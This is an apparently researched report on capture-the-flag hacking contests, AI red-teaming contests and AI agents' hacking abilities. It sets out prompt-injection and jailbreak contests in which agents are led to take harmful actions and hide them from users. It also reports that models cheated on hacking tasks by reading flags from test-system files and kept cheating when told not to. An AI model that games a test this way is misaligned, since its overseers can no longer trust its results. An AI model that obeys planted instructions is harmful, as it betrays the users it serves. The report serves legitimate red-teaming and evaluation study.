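Companies and governments already fund hacking contests without such a study. The sponsors of picoCTF in 2018 included Boeing, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Governments also fund national teams. The European Cyber Security Challenge grew from 30 competitors from three countries in 2014, its first year, to 200 competitors from 20 countries in 2019.

Wee and colleagues suggest that recruiters at these events focus on first-time attendees, who were more interested in learning about careers than people who had attended at least three times (3.81 against 3.17 on a five-point scale). But newcomers have the shortest record for recruiters to judge. Finalists have shown more skill, though many may already have jobs.

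Contests can also offer less contact with employers than they advertise. CyberChallenge.IT promises to put young people in direct touch with companies, but students from the 2019 programme told De Zan that people from industry had visited only once or twice in three months. The one interviewee who reached the national final described a careers event there with about ten firms. After the 2020 programme, 55 per cent of survey respondents did not know of any particular job in security.

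People who do know what they want may still find no junior job. One Italian student had applied for internships around the world and concluded that "the sector wants people with experience". In *Vulnerability Discovery for All*, Fulton, Katcher and colleagues quote a graduate who found "entry level" advertisements asking for eight years' experience. A good contest result might help them stand out, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Researchers could test this by sending employers pairs of similar applications, only one of which mentions a contest. Employers may trust a professional exam more than a contest result, especially now that an AI system might have earned some of the contestant's points.

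Companies looking for AI testers have some reason to recruit among contest players. Only 16 per cent of De Zan's respondents wanted to stay in security rather than consider other fields. The most popular alternative was artificial intelligence, which 55 per cent chose.

### Parts of the job that contests leave out

Contest players know there is a flag to find, but professional testers do not know whether a system has any serious weakness, so they have to decide when to stop looking. They also have to agree with the client on what they may attack, which is called scoping. In a contest, the organisers set the scope.

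Scoring also gives players a poor sense of severity, meaning how much harm a weakness could do. Clients care about that harm, but points reward difficulty. The bakery challenge lost most of its points because so many teams solved it, yet the same mistake would alarm the owner of a real shop. People who report real bugs may have to argue about how severe they are. One person interviewed by Fulton and colleagues expected a payment, but the company classed the report as "informational" and backed out.

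Contests scored by a program also don't require players to write a report that a client could understand and act on. The closest equivalent is a write-up, which is written for other hackers. Flags may still be a fair test of understanding. Vykopal and colleagues cite research by Chothia and Novakovic in which students' success at getting flags closely matched their marks for written answers on the same challenges. Organisers can also test communication directly, as CyberChallenge.IT did in 2020, when its national final included a presentation to a jury of experts.

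Defence is another weak spot. Only five of the 31 exercises that Votipka and colleagues reviewed asked players to write or repair code securely. The organisers had a practical reason, which is that a program can recognise a flag easily but cannot easily tell whether a repair really works. One contest, Build It, Break It, Fix It, gets round this by using the players as testers. Each team writes a program, the other teams attack it, and the first team then repairs whatever they found. (Some of the *HackEd* researchers are affiliated with this contest.)

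Only nine of the 31 exercises included any challenge as complicated as real software, and many organisers avoided realism on purpose. Google's organisers said players could spend most of their weekend on the early work of exploring a target, which real testing requires. HackEDU, a training company, found a compromise by rebuilding weaknesses from public bug reports as small exercises.

The missing skills may matter more for AI red teaming. A tester who noticed a mistake like the Air Canada chatbot's would have to explain why it mattered.

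### Who stays away

Beginners often find contests forbidding. Vykopal and colleagues say this is usually because the problems are too hard, and some are deliberately vague or depend on guesswork. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) mainly studies a technically capable novice who learned with AI help. The novice had assumed that contests were for an elite and did not know where to start. One of Fulton and colleagues' interviewees recalled being told to "SSH into here" at a first contest, with no explanation that SSH is a way of logging in to another computer.

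picoCTF's answer was to publish short guides and add a category of problems on basic skills such as using a command line. DEF CON opened an Academy for newcomers in 2025, with laptops and more than 20 student helpers. According to Arizona State University's *Teaching the world to hack (for good)*, about 2,500 people took part and solved more than 1,300 problems. That is roughly one problem for every two people, so for many visitors it was probably more of a taster than a course.

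Few women take part in hacking contests. They made up about 5 per cent of the CSAW players in the 2016 survey, and 71 per cent of respondents had played in all-male teams. In Italy, women were 12 per cent of the applicants who answered De Zan's first survey, but only 7 per cent of the admitted students who answered it. The profession has a similar imbalance. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, surveyed 3,493 hackers and found that 94 per cent were men.

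Contests are therefore not the only cause, so making them friendlier would not fully solve the problem. Fulton and colleagues interviewed 16 people from marginalised groups who look for software vulnerabilities, and eight described sexism against themselves or someone close to them. Three used anonymous handles to avoid discrimination. The picoCTF team has tried to bring more women into contests by running a workshop at WiCyS, an organisation for women in cybersecurity, where participants learned to write challenges as well as solve them. CyberChallenge.IT also made recruiting more women an official aim, though the figures from 2020 suggest that it was still far from achieving it.

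Schools can reach children who would never sign up for a contest on their own, but *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of contests in schools, found that many schools lack suitable equipment and teachers who know the subject. Free materials help with some of these shortages, and 40 American high schools worked the first picoCTF contest into their teaching. The review also found that competition motivates some pupils and stresses others.

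Adults with jobs and families have the most trouble fitting in contests. Five of Fulton and colleagues' interviewees said they had to learn in their own time, and five mentioned the cost of training. One wanted to return to computing but had spent about eight years in logistics because her family needed the money. She would have been too old for CyberChallenge.IT, which takes people aged 16 to 23. Practice sites that stay open all year suit such people better, and 18 of the 31 exercises in *HackEd* worked that way from the start. Many weekend contests also leave their problems online afterwards, but by then the teams have gone home and the rankings are final. An AI contest that ran only over a weekend would shut out some useful testers, such as a nurse on weekend shifts who could recognise dangerous medical advice from a chatbot.

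## What have AI red-teaming contests shown about the skills the work needs?

AI red-teaming contests have shown that people without technical training can be very good at making a chatbot break its rules. But that is only part of the job, and probably a shrinking part, because companies increasingly want people to test agents. The whole job requires hacking, statistics and knowledge of particular subjects. Few people have all three, and hacking contests teach only some of these skills.

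People in the field also disagree about whether AI red teaming is part of computer security. If it is, teaching hackers about AI is the quickest way to get more testers. Otherwise, a company might do better to recruit nurses, lawyers and sociologists and teach them to test.

### Is AI red teaming a branch of security?

Anusha Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that it is. Their main point is that real attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the model or in the software around it, so a team that tests only one of the two is not imitating an attacker. With the shopkeeper's email agent, for example, stricter permissions would have protected the customer list even if the model could still be fooled.

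They support this with a review of 69 published papers on security red teams and 99 on AI red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but no security paper did. None of the AI papers covered the stages in which a security team agrees terms with the client, scans the target and analyses it for weaknesses. Each group seems to lack skills that the other has. The review covers only published work, though, and companies' own red teams may well do more. A critic could also read the figures as a sign that these are two different jobs.

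The practical argument for extending security to cover AI is harder to dismiss, because security already has rules of engagement, ways of modelling an attacker, disclosure procedures and free tools, all of which took decades to develop. Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has already absorbed the internet, cloud computing and connected devices, and think extending it again would take fewer resources than starting afresh. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, takes the same view in *AI Red Teaming*, where it treats the practice as one part of software testing and urges evaluators to "avoid reinventing the wheel".

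The argument against relying on security skills alone is that AI can cause harms security testers don't usually look for. They mostly worry about damage to the organisation that owns the system, such as lost money or reputation. But a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice hurts the patient, even if nobody has broken into the system, and whoever tests for that has to know what good advice looks like. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, argues that as well as trying out prompts, testers should think critically about the organisation that builds a model and the society that will use it. Majumdar and colleagues likewise want red teams to question how a company governs its AI and the assumptions behind a design.

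*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats the criticism that developers' in-house teams are too alike to find everything, and that they favour the kinds of harm the developer has already listed over those that users would name. Some critics add that security could impose the wrong structure on AI red teaming, which is still changing fast.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sinha and colleagues tell red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about weapons. Their opponents don't claim that a sociologist could check an agent's permissions. CSET (2024), reporting from that year's DEF CON, concluded that prompting a model and attacking a network need different expertise and that neither can replace the other. The two sides still disagree mostly about who should lead and whom to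 train first. Contests offer some evidence on this because very different people can attempt the same task.

### DEF CON asks for better evidence

More than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at a 2023 DEF CON event, which was held in partnership with the White House and was easy to join. They looked for single prompts that would draw an unwanted response from several models. The event showed that large numbers of people could do this work, but not how often any of the models failed.

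The organisers of the 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, were more demanding. They gave everyone one model, a version of OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, along with its model card, a document that describes what a model should do and where it falls short. They counted something as a flaw only if it departed significantly from the card. Some of the card's claims were statistical, such as the claim that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer was not enough to disprove that claim. Players had to show that the model failed to refuse more than 5 per cent of such questions.

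Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the grand prize for the best single submission and wrote an account of how. Shea-Blymyer started with a jailbreak, as with any new model, and earned a bounty for it after adding some statistics the judges wanted. On the second day, the organisers introduced a harder tier that required hundreds of samples. Shea-Blymyer was confused at first and asked an organiser how a flaw differed from a vulnerability. The organiser explained, roughly, that players should be attacking the model card instead of the model.

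The model's card didn't mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble after using ChatGPT for research, guessed that the omission was harmful, and showed that the model gave wrong legal advice and described legislation that did not exist. The first eight prompts worked most of the time, but the judges asked for 20 different ones. The finding led to a new warning on the card that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified person.

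Very little of that was hacking. Shea-Blymyer credits the win to understanding what a flaw was, knowing in general what language models get wrong, and sensing which mistakes would hurt people. Shea-Blymyer still recommends a panel of lawyers for anyone who wants to test legal advice properly. This is one winner's story, and Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at an AI policy centre, is not a typical member of the public.

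Judging the DEF CON contest also took a lot of work. A program can check the bakery flag instantly, but a team of judges read every DEF CON report and worked through the weekend. They had to restrict entries to English because they struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean.

### How many failures make a flaw?

Suppose a model card claims that a medical chatbot gets questions about drug doses wrong 1 per cent of the time. A tester asks it 300 different questions about doses and finds 15 wrong answers. If the card were right, the tester should have found about three, since 1 per cent of 300 is 3. The tester might have been unlucky, so the next step is to work out how unlucky. The probability of 15 or more failures in 300 independent tries, when each fails with probability 0.01, is

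P(X ≥ 15) = Σ C(300, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(300−k), summed from k = 15 to 300,

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 300 answers are wrong. The sum comes to about 0.0000005. A model that really failed 1 per cent of the time would do this badly about once in two million such tests, so the card is almost certainly wrong. The best estimate of the true rate is 15 in 300, or 5 per cent.

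With five wrong answers instead of 15, the tester would have much less to report, because a model that failed 1 per cent of the time would produce five or more in about 18 per cent of such tests. The tester would have to ask many more questions before accusing anyone.

The bakery player needed none of this because the shop's server would make the same mistake every time, so one working exploit proved the bug. A chatbot's answers vary because the model generates text partly at random, so a single bad answer shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

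Choosing the questions is harder than doing the arithmetic. If the tester asks one question 300 times and gets 15 wrong answers, the result applies to that question and is weak evidence about doses in general. This is presumably why the DEF CON judges asked Shea-Blymyer for 20 different prompts. If the tester asks 3,000 questions and reports only the worst 300, the calculation is worthless. Statistics also can't settle which failures matter. Shea-Blymyer wonders whether a card that lists a 95 per cent refusal rate needs correcting if the model refuses only 90 per cent of toxic questions about left-handed people.

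A single example is enough to prove some AI flaws. If a shopkeeper's AI agent must never send the customer list to a stranger, one such email shows that it can, whereas testing a claim that it fails 1 per cent of the time would take a sample. People can often name in advance actions that an agent should never take, so contests built around agents can look much more like ordinary hacking contests.

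### Hackers try chatbots

In September 2025 HackerOne, a bug bounty company, and Hack The Box, which runs training for hackers, held a ten-day AI contest in the jeopardy format, with 11 challenges that each had a flag. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the contest logs. In nine challenges, players had to get protected information out of an AI system, such as a secret code or somebody's performance review. In the other two, they had to make the system misjudge something, for instance by giving a support ticket too high a priority.

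Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge. Of those, 213 solved the introductory challenge and 74 solved the last one. Bozdemir and colleagues see a sharp divide between an elite and everyone else. They also stress that 98 per cent of active players solved the first challenge, which is less impressive than it sounds because they defined an active player as someone who had solved at least one challenge, and this was the easiest. Most of the people who registered solved nothing, and many of them may never have tried.

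Among active players, the median time between opening a first challenge and solving one was about 20 minutes, and the median player went on to solve 10 of the 11 challenges. People who sign up for a contest on a hacking site evidently learn simple attacks on chatbots quickly, if they don't already know them.

Unlike the others, the last challenge required several linked steps to get past the controls on who could see which records. All but one of the players who solved it had solved at least ten challenges in total. The Order of the Overflow had complained that DEF CON's older contest also rarely required players to chain weaknesses together.

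Bozdemir and colleagues also report that players succeeded more often at misleading the AI (82.5 per cent on average) than at extracting data (74.6 per cent). This difference is weak evidence, because only two challenges involved misleading the AI, and the nine that involved extracting data included the very hard last one. The analysis doesn't break down results by profession, so it doesn't show whether experienced hackers beat newcomers.

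The organisers found AI challenges harder to design than ordinary ones. The intended solution doesn't always work, because the model may respond differently each time, and unintended solutions are difficult to block. Some teams solved the last challenge without using the feature the organisers had built for solving it. The organisers accepted these solutions because they were grading only the result.

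### Contests for the general public

Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, has tried the opposite approach of recruiting as widely as possible. In September and October 2024 it ran a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tested three language models in three roles, trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong or plan absurd trips, and a film and television guide give away endings.

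A hacker has no obvious advantage at most of this. Someone who cooks for a child with a nut allergy might spot a dangerous recipe sooner than a reverse engineer. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second test at CAMLIS, a security conference, in late October 2024. There, two teams attacked office software that four owners of AI models had submitted for testing. Kennedy and colleagues say the testers came from a wide range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines.

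An open contest can therefore find a varied group of capable testers without requiring a diploma. It is less clear that the variety improved the testing. Kennedy and colleagues do not compare their testers with a team of specialists working the same number of hours, and several of these researchers worked for Humane Intelligence, so they were judging their own events. The organisers had also invited AI researchers and security professionals to apply, so the 457 were not a cross-section of the public.

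The case for outsiders is much stronger for language. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran an exercise across nine countries and nine languages to look for bias specific to local cultures. A tester who has never lived somewhere can easily miss an insult or stereotype that any local would recognise. Hacking skill doesn't make up for that, as the DEF CON judges discovered with Japanese and Korean. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the results also gave Singapore's government data for building new standard tests.

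### The Arena moves from chatbots to agents

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for leading AI developers, has run public contests since September 2024. Its platform, the Arena, grew out of the first, a "Jailbreaking Championship". The table lists the contests with the fullest published figures. These figures come from Gray Swan (2024), Gray Swan (2025), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

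| Contest | Models | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, September–October 2024 | 25 | 631 | 100,000 | Not given | $40,000 |
| Agents, March–April 2025 | 22 | Not given | 1.8 million | 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Hidden instructions to agents, late 2025 | 13 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 26 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | Not given |

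By December 2026 the Arena had hosted 19 challenges against 147 models and paid out more than $1 million. About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded in each of the last three contests in the table. The similar rates are probably a coincidence, since the tasks and models changed a great deal between contests.

Gray Swan's early contest suited clever amateurs. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that players could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan has also told newcomers that some of its best testers started with no formal background, and that writers, lawyers and students can find a place on the Arena.

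The lawyer is a counterexample to the idea that only hackers can do this work, but is only one person, and Gray Swan benefits from persuading people that anyone can join. Other regulars have the background one would expect. *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, who competed in more than 1,000 Arena challenges in under a year. Gray Swan could show whether the lawyer is an exception by publishing the occupations of its top hundred players.

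The task changed in March 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute sponsored a contest on agents. Players now had to make an agent do something specific that it should not do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a case in which an assistant looks up another patient's medical records and discloses them.

The late 2025 contest on indirect prompt injection shows most clearly how far red teaming had moved beyond chatting with a model. Dziemian and colleagues designed 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents with tools for jobs such as shopping or healthcare, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operated a computer through its screen. Players wrote the text that an attacker might hide in an email, a file or a web page. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and then give its user a final answer with no sign that anything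 had gone wrong. In one scenario, they had to make an agent sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Judging was mostly automatic. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, much as a program checks a flag in a hacking contest. In 34, an AI judge also scored the agent's final answer, mainly on how well it hid the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against the toughest model to 8.5 per cent against the weakest, and a few skilled players had an outsized influence on the results. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so there is no sign that the players as a whole improved over the two main weeks, although the organisers kept adding new scenarios.

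The organisers also did some of the hardest work for the players by showing them the whole conversation leading up to the attack and telling them which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to find out what tools the agent had and decide what was worth stealing. As in many ordinary hacking contests, the players did none of this, so even the most realistic of these contests provides little evidence of who is good at choosing a target.

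NIST supports contests like this because real attackers keep adapting to the defences they meet, which a fixed set of test questions can't do. Gray Swan ran the contest repeatedly until August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Others have held contests too, including the security company CrowdStrike, which ran a $100,000 challenge in September 2026.

### Are there fewer people who can do it?

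In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest, IPI Black, which offered $300,000 for attacks on agents. Its sponsors included Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The agents were set up as companies actually run them. In its *Latest News*, Gray Swan advertised the new platform as more accessible to people of all backgrounds.

Setting up an attack on an agent takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and Fredrikson told Kahn he thinks the pool of people both able and willing to test the leading models has shrunk as a result. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members. That number has not fallen, but Fredrikson said it would have without a lot of work by the company.

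The figures from the following month fit this view but do not prove it. The Hazard Hunt attracted 4,508 people, about seven times as many as the first contest, but only 1,179 of them, or 26 per cent, broke any model. There is evidently no shortage of willing people. However, Gray Swan has not published the same percentage for its earlier contests, and developers have made their models much harder to break since 2024, so a player whose skill stayed the same would succeed less often now. The pool of capable people may have shrunk only because breaking a model now takes more skill.

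Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become "pretty competent" at red teaming without years of experience. The new Arena offers what amounts to a course, with beginners' challenges that stay open between the big contests, certificates for those who finish the training, and invitations for the best performers to join tests for real clients. The idea goes back to June 2025, when Gray Swan (2025) started weekly practice challenges. By then it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from among the players.

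This is the closest thing AI red teaming has to the bakery player's route from an open contest to a job, and one company, Gray Swan, provides nearly all of it. Nobody has published evidence of how much people learn along the way, which is also true of most hacking contests. Gray Swan could find out more easily than most organizers because it has a record of what each player attempted and when they first succeeded.

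### The same attack, thousands of times

Contest totals can exaggerate how much the players have discovered, since 8,000 successful attacks may contain only a few dozen distinct ideas. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported that training agents on more prompt injection attacks had left them easier to hijack, and warned that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated.

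The Arena's figures are open to this doubt. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from the late 2025 results, so an attack with one word changed would count as a new success. They also found general strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. This points to a weakness that the models share, but it also means that a player with one good idea could score repeatedly.

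Jeopardy contests avoid the problem by awarding points for each flag only once. A player who has solved "Day-Old Bread" has to learn something else to earn more points. AI contests that reward each success could instead give full credit only for attacks that work in a new way, although somebody would have to judge what counts as new.

### Testers tend to find what they are told to look for

Writing the instructions for a test takes skill too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. It identified 13 ways the instructions varied, such as their length, whether they included examples, and whether they explained what counted as harm. Anthropic's early request to make the AI "behave badly" is near the short end, while others run to several hundred words.

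They then tested how much the wording of the instructions mattered. An AI model rewrote five real sets of instructions to ask for each of three types of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker followed each version to prepare 100 attacks and tried each attack on five models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another AI system judged whether each attempt had worked.

Including examples in the instructions raised the success rate of attacks from 14.4 to 21.7 per cent, while including definitions of harm lowered it from 18.7 to 15.1 per cent. Short and long instructions both led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones. The most important result for anyone planning a test is that the type of harm testers were told to look for mattered nearly as much as the model they attacked. Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on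 average, and changing the model shifted them by about 1.31.

AI agents carried out these attacks, so the experiment can't show how a nurse or a hacker would respond to the same words. The findings on examples and definitions are also weak because they rest on only five original texts, which differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They still sensibly conclude that a test may turn up few harms of a certain kind either because the model is safe or because nobody asked the testers to look for them. If a contest pays only for leaked secrets, participants will mostly find those, whatever their backgrounds.

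### Which skills do CTF players already have?

The contests support both sides of the dispute, but for different targets. The case for using security people is stronger for testing agents, where an attack runs through software and a program can often check the result, than for tests where someone has to recognise bad legal advice or a local insult. No study has compared capture-the-flag players with other people on the same AI tasks, so the last column of this list is a judgement based on how the two kinds of contest work.

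| Skill | Where it matters | Do CTF players have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probing an unfamiliar system patiently until it misbehaves | Every contest described here | Yes |
| Tracing what data and tools a system can reach | Agents, which often fail where the model meets other software | Yes, especially those who specialise in web challenges |
| Linking several steps into one attack | The last HackerOne challenge, which 74 of 217 active players solved | The best ones do |
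| Persuading a model in ordinary language | Chatbots, and the Melbourne lawyer's success on the Arena | Many do, or learn it quickly |
| Finding new kinds of failure instead of repeating one | Any contest that pays for each success | Partly, since a flag pays only once |
| Writing a report that a developer can act on | DEF CON in 2024, where judges asked for more evidence | Partly, from write-ups |
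| Deciding what is worth attacking | Real tests, since contest organisers usually choose the target | Rarely |
| Measuring how often a model fails | Any claim that allows for some failures | Rarely, since one flag settles the matter |
| Knowing a profession, language or culture | Legal and medical advice, and Singapore's nine-country exercise | Only by chance |
| Judging whether an answer is harmful, and arguing the case | Flaws such as the Air Canada chatbot's mistake | No |
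| Writing instructions for other testers | Planning a test, whether people or AI agents carry it out | Only if they have organised contests |

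## Now that AI can do the hacking, what are contests and human testers for?

AI agents can now solve most of the challenges in an ordinary hacking contest, so submitting a flag no longer shows that a player could have found it alone. Contests can still teach people, and closely supervised ones can still identify talented players. Software has also begun to outperform people at some attacks on AI systems, so human red teamers are now needed less to carry out attacks and more to choose what to test and decide what counts as harm.

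### One category after another

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what AI has done to hacking contests. The four researchers, all at the University of Warwick, lead the competition programme of a student security society. They combined published test results with what they saw in contests during the 2025–26 season, including some they played in. They also read public forums where players argue about AI, and interviewed two players and a challenge designer for 30 to 60 minutes each. Three interviews are too few to show what players in general think, and one interviewee had seen an outline of the study beforehand.

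When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, players used it to write small scripts. Cryptography challenges were the first that language models could solve, because they consist mostly of text and code that a model can read directly. Compiled programs were harder because a model could not easily read them, and attacking one usually requires running it in a debugger, looking at what happened and trying again, which early chatbots could not do.

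Agents took programs apart, read the error messages and corrected their first guesses. At one live event, an agent solved a head-to-head challenge and submitted the flag before its player realised he had won. Players noticed another jump in agents' ability in January and February 2026, which Macaulay and colleagues attributed mainly to models that could process a whole challenge and a long record of their own attempts at once.

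Some organisers were slow to notice that AI could solve their challenges. Before one university contest for beginners, the organisers told researchers that AI was not much help and that the contest needed no policy on it. An agent the researchers later built as an experiment solved 20 of the contest's challenges in under ten minutes.

AI agents would have solved "Day-Old Bread" quickly too. Changing an order number to see somebody else's order is one of the standard web attacks that Macaulay and colleagues say agents now carry out reliably.

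AI also did well in hard contests. At Insomni'hack, the top team used it to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one was a file of about eight gigabytes, too big for the AI tools to take in. Another was a video game on a real console, and the third, called Socializer, required players to trick the organisers in person. In the 2026 qualifier for DiceCTF, a prominent international contest, AI solved every challenge in the "pwn" category except the hardest, an attack on the core of the Linux operating system.

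The obvious ways of making challenges harder don't help much. Organisers can strip the labels out of a program or bury the weakness in a huge amount of code, but this annoys people more than it slows down an AI agent, which reads code far faster. An original idea works better until somebody publishes a write-up. Write-ups have helped beginners catch up with experts, but they also become training material that helps the next model catch up, and beginners have to compete against it.

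### What still defeats AI?

In mid-2026, Macaulay and colleagues thought AI still struggled with a few kinds of challenge, including cryptography that required new mathematics, web vulnerabilities that depended on precise timing or an application's unusual logic, the hardest attacks on operating systems, and anything physical or social. They expected the list to shrink, and it has.

They explained the cryptography results by saying that models recombine patterns from their training data and cannot produce genuinely new mathematics. This was already wrong when the study appeared in July, because in May an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Organisers can't count on a need for new mathematics to stop agents from solving challenges, though the disproof doesn't show that agents can now solve every advanced cryptography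 challenge.

Human testers' advantage over AI in attacking operating systems is shrinking too. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found exploitable, previously unknown weaknesses in browsers and operating systems by itself. The model also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of attacking software, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that it scored only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. That gap is roughly what we would expect if models do best on weaknesses that people have already written about, though the recent ones may simply have been harder.

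Some targets were still too hard for AI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware in which the model solved 39 per cent of "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

A contest challenge is much smaller than a real attack. To test something closer to a real attack, the UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an attacker has to work through step by step. The institute reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its earlier ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. Those networks were small and poorly defended.

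The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The range followed many of the usual rules for good defence and had no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs. The institute's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

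The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public would not get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also explains that no security team was trying to stop the attack and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the models linked steps along routes that nobody had planned. Making a contest more realistic will probably not stop AI from winning it.

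### Agents against human teams

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) wrote that jeopardy contests had become "a solved game" for good agents. They work for Alias Robotics, which sells CAI, the agent they discuss. CAI entered five contests in 2025.

| Contest | Field | Best position | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 teams | 6th | 21st, and first among AI teams |
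| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams | 22nd | 859th |
| Dragos OT | Over 1,200 teams | 1st | 6th |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 teams | 14th | 21st |
| NeuroGrid | 155 AI teams | 1st | 1st |

The headline claims rely heavily on the third column. CAI's final positions understate what it could do, because its operators often stopped it early, for example after three hours of Cyber Apocalypse. But early stopping does not fully explain those positions. In the Dragos contest, on the security of industrial equipment, CAI scored its last points after about 20 hours, when it had run out of challenges it was confident of solving. Its operators paused it at hour 24, and human teams kept scoring until five of them were ahead.

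CAI's one outright win, at NeuroGrid in November 2025, was over other AI teams. The organiser, Hack The Box, also gave the challenges to people working without AI, and says the comparison covered 1,337 human-only teams and 156 teams with AI agents. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

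Across the whole field, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. Among the top 5 per cent, the ratio was only 1.69, although the best AI teams worked three to four times faster. Part of the 3.2-fold gap may arise because people who set up an agent for a contest are probably keener than the average human team. The results are also more than a year old and predate the models that beat Zero Energy.

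Lower-ranked teams that used AI were 12.5 per cent slower than similar teams without it, often because they got stuck in loops, according to SecurityBrief US. Macaulay and colleagues noticed the same danger in their own contests. A player who has never done the work by hand may follow a model's confident wrong answer for hours.

By 2026 the strongest teams routinely used AI agents. In Hack The Box's yearly contest for company security teams, 17 of the top 25 had a registered agent, Pogorelec writes. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2 per cent of the flags, but that figure presumably leaves out flags that players found with a chatbot's help and submitted themselves. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26 hours two years earlier. Fifteen teams finished every challenge, up from two. Hack The Box can't say how much of this was due to AI, because the challenges and the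 teams changed as well.

An agent can obtain a flag without breaking in. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, with a separate check of how each model got its answer. In 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes, the model had cheated, for instance by looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the testing system's files. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not end it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports similar behaviour in all five models that the institute checked. Contest results and benchmark scores may therefore overstate agents' abilities unless someone checks how the agents got their answers.

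### What players think

Macaulay and colleagues found five recurring positions in players' arguments about AI. Some players see it as one more tool, no different in principle from a search engine. Others call it cheating, because a model can work out the solution, while a search engine only finds information. A more moderate group would allow AI for explaining familiar material, or in beginners' contests, but not where rankings are at stake. Some players object only to secret use and want every team to say afterwards what it used.

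The remaining complaint is that if AI decides the result, the team that can afford the most of it has an advantage. One team reportedly spent about $8,000 on model credits at a European contest in October 2025.

The interviewees, who appear under pseudonyms, have views that are harder to classify. Elmer, a cryptography player good enough for a national team, objects to agents but not to asking a chatbot to explain a concept. He used to feel he had a chance in contests, but now every challenge already has dozens of solves when he gets to it, which he finds "very demotivating". He also helped run an event for younger players that supplied a restricted AI model that would explain ideas but not find the weakness. Many teams tried to make it solve the challenges, failed, and lost interest instead of trying themselves.

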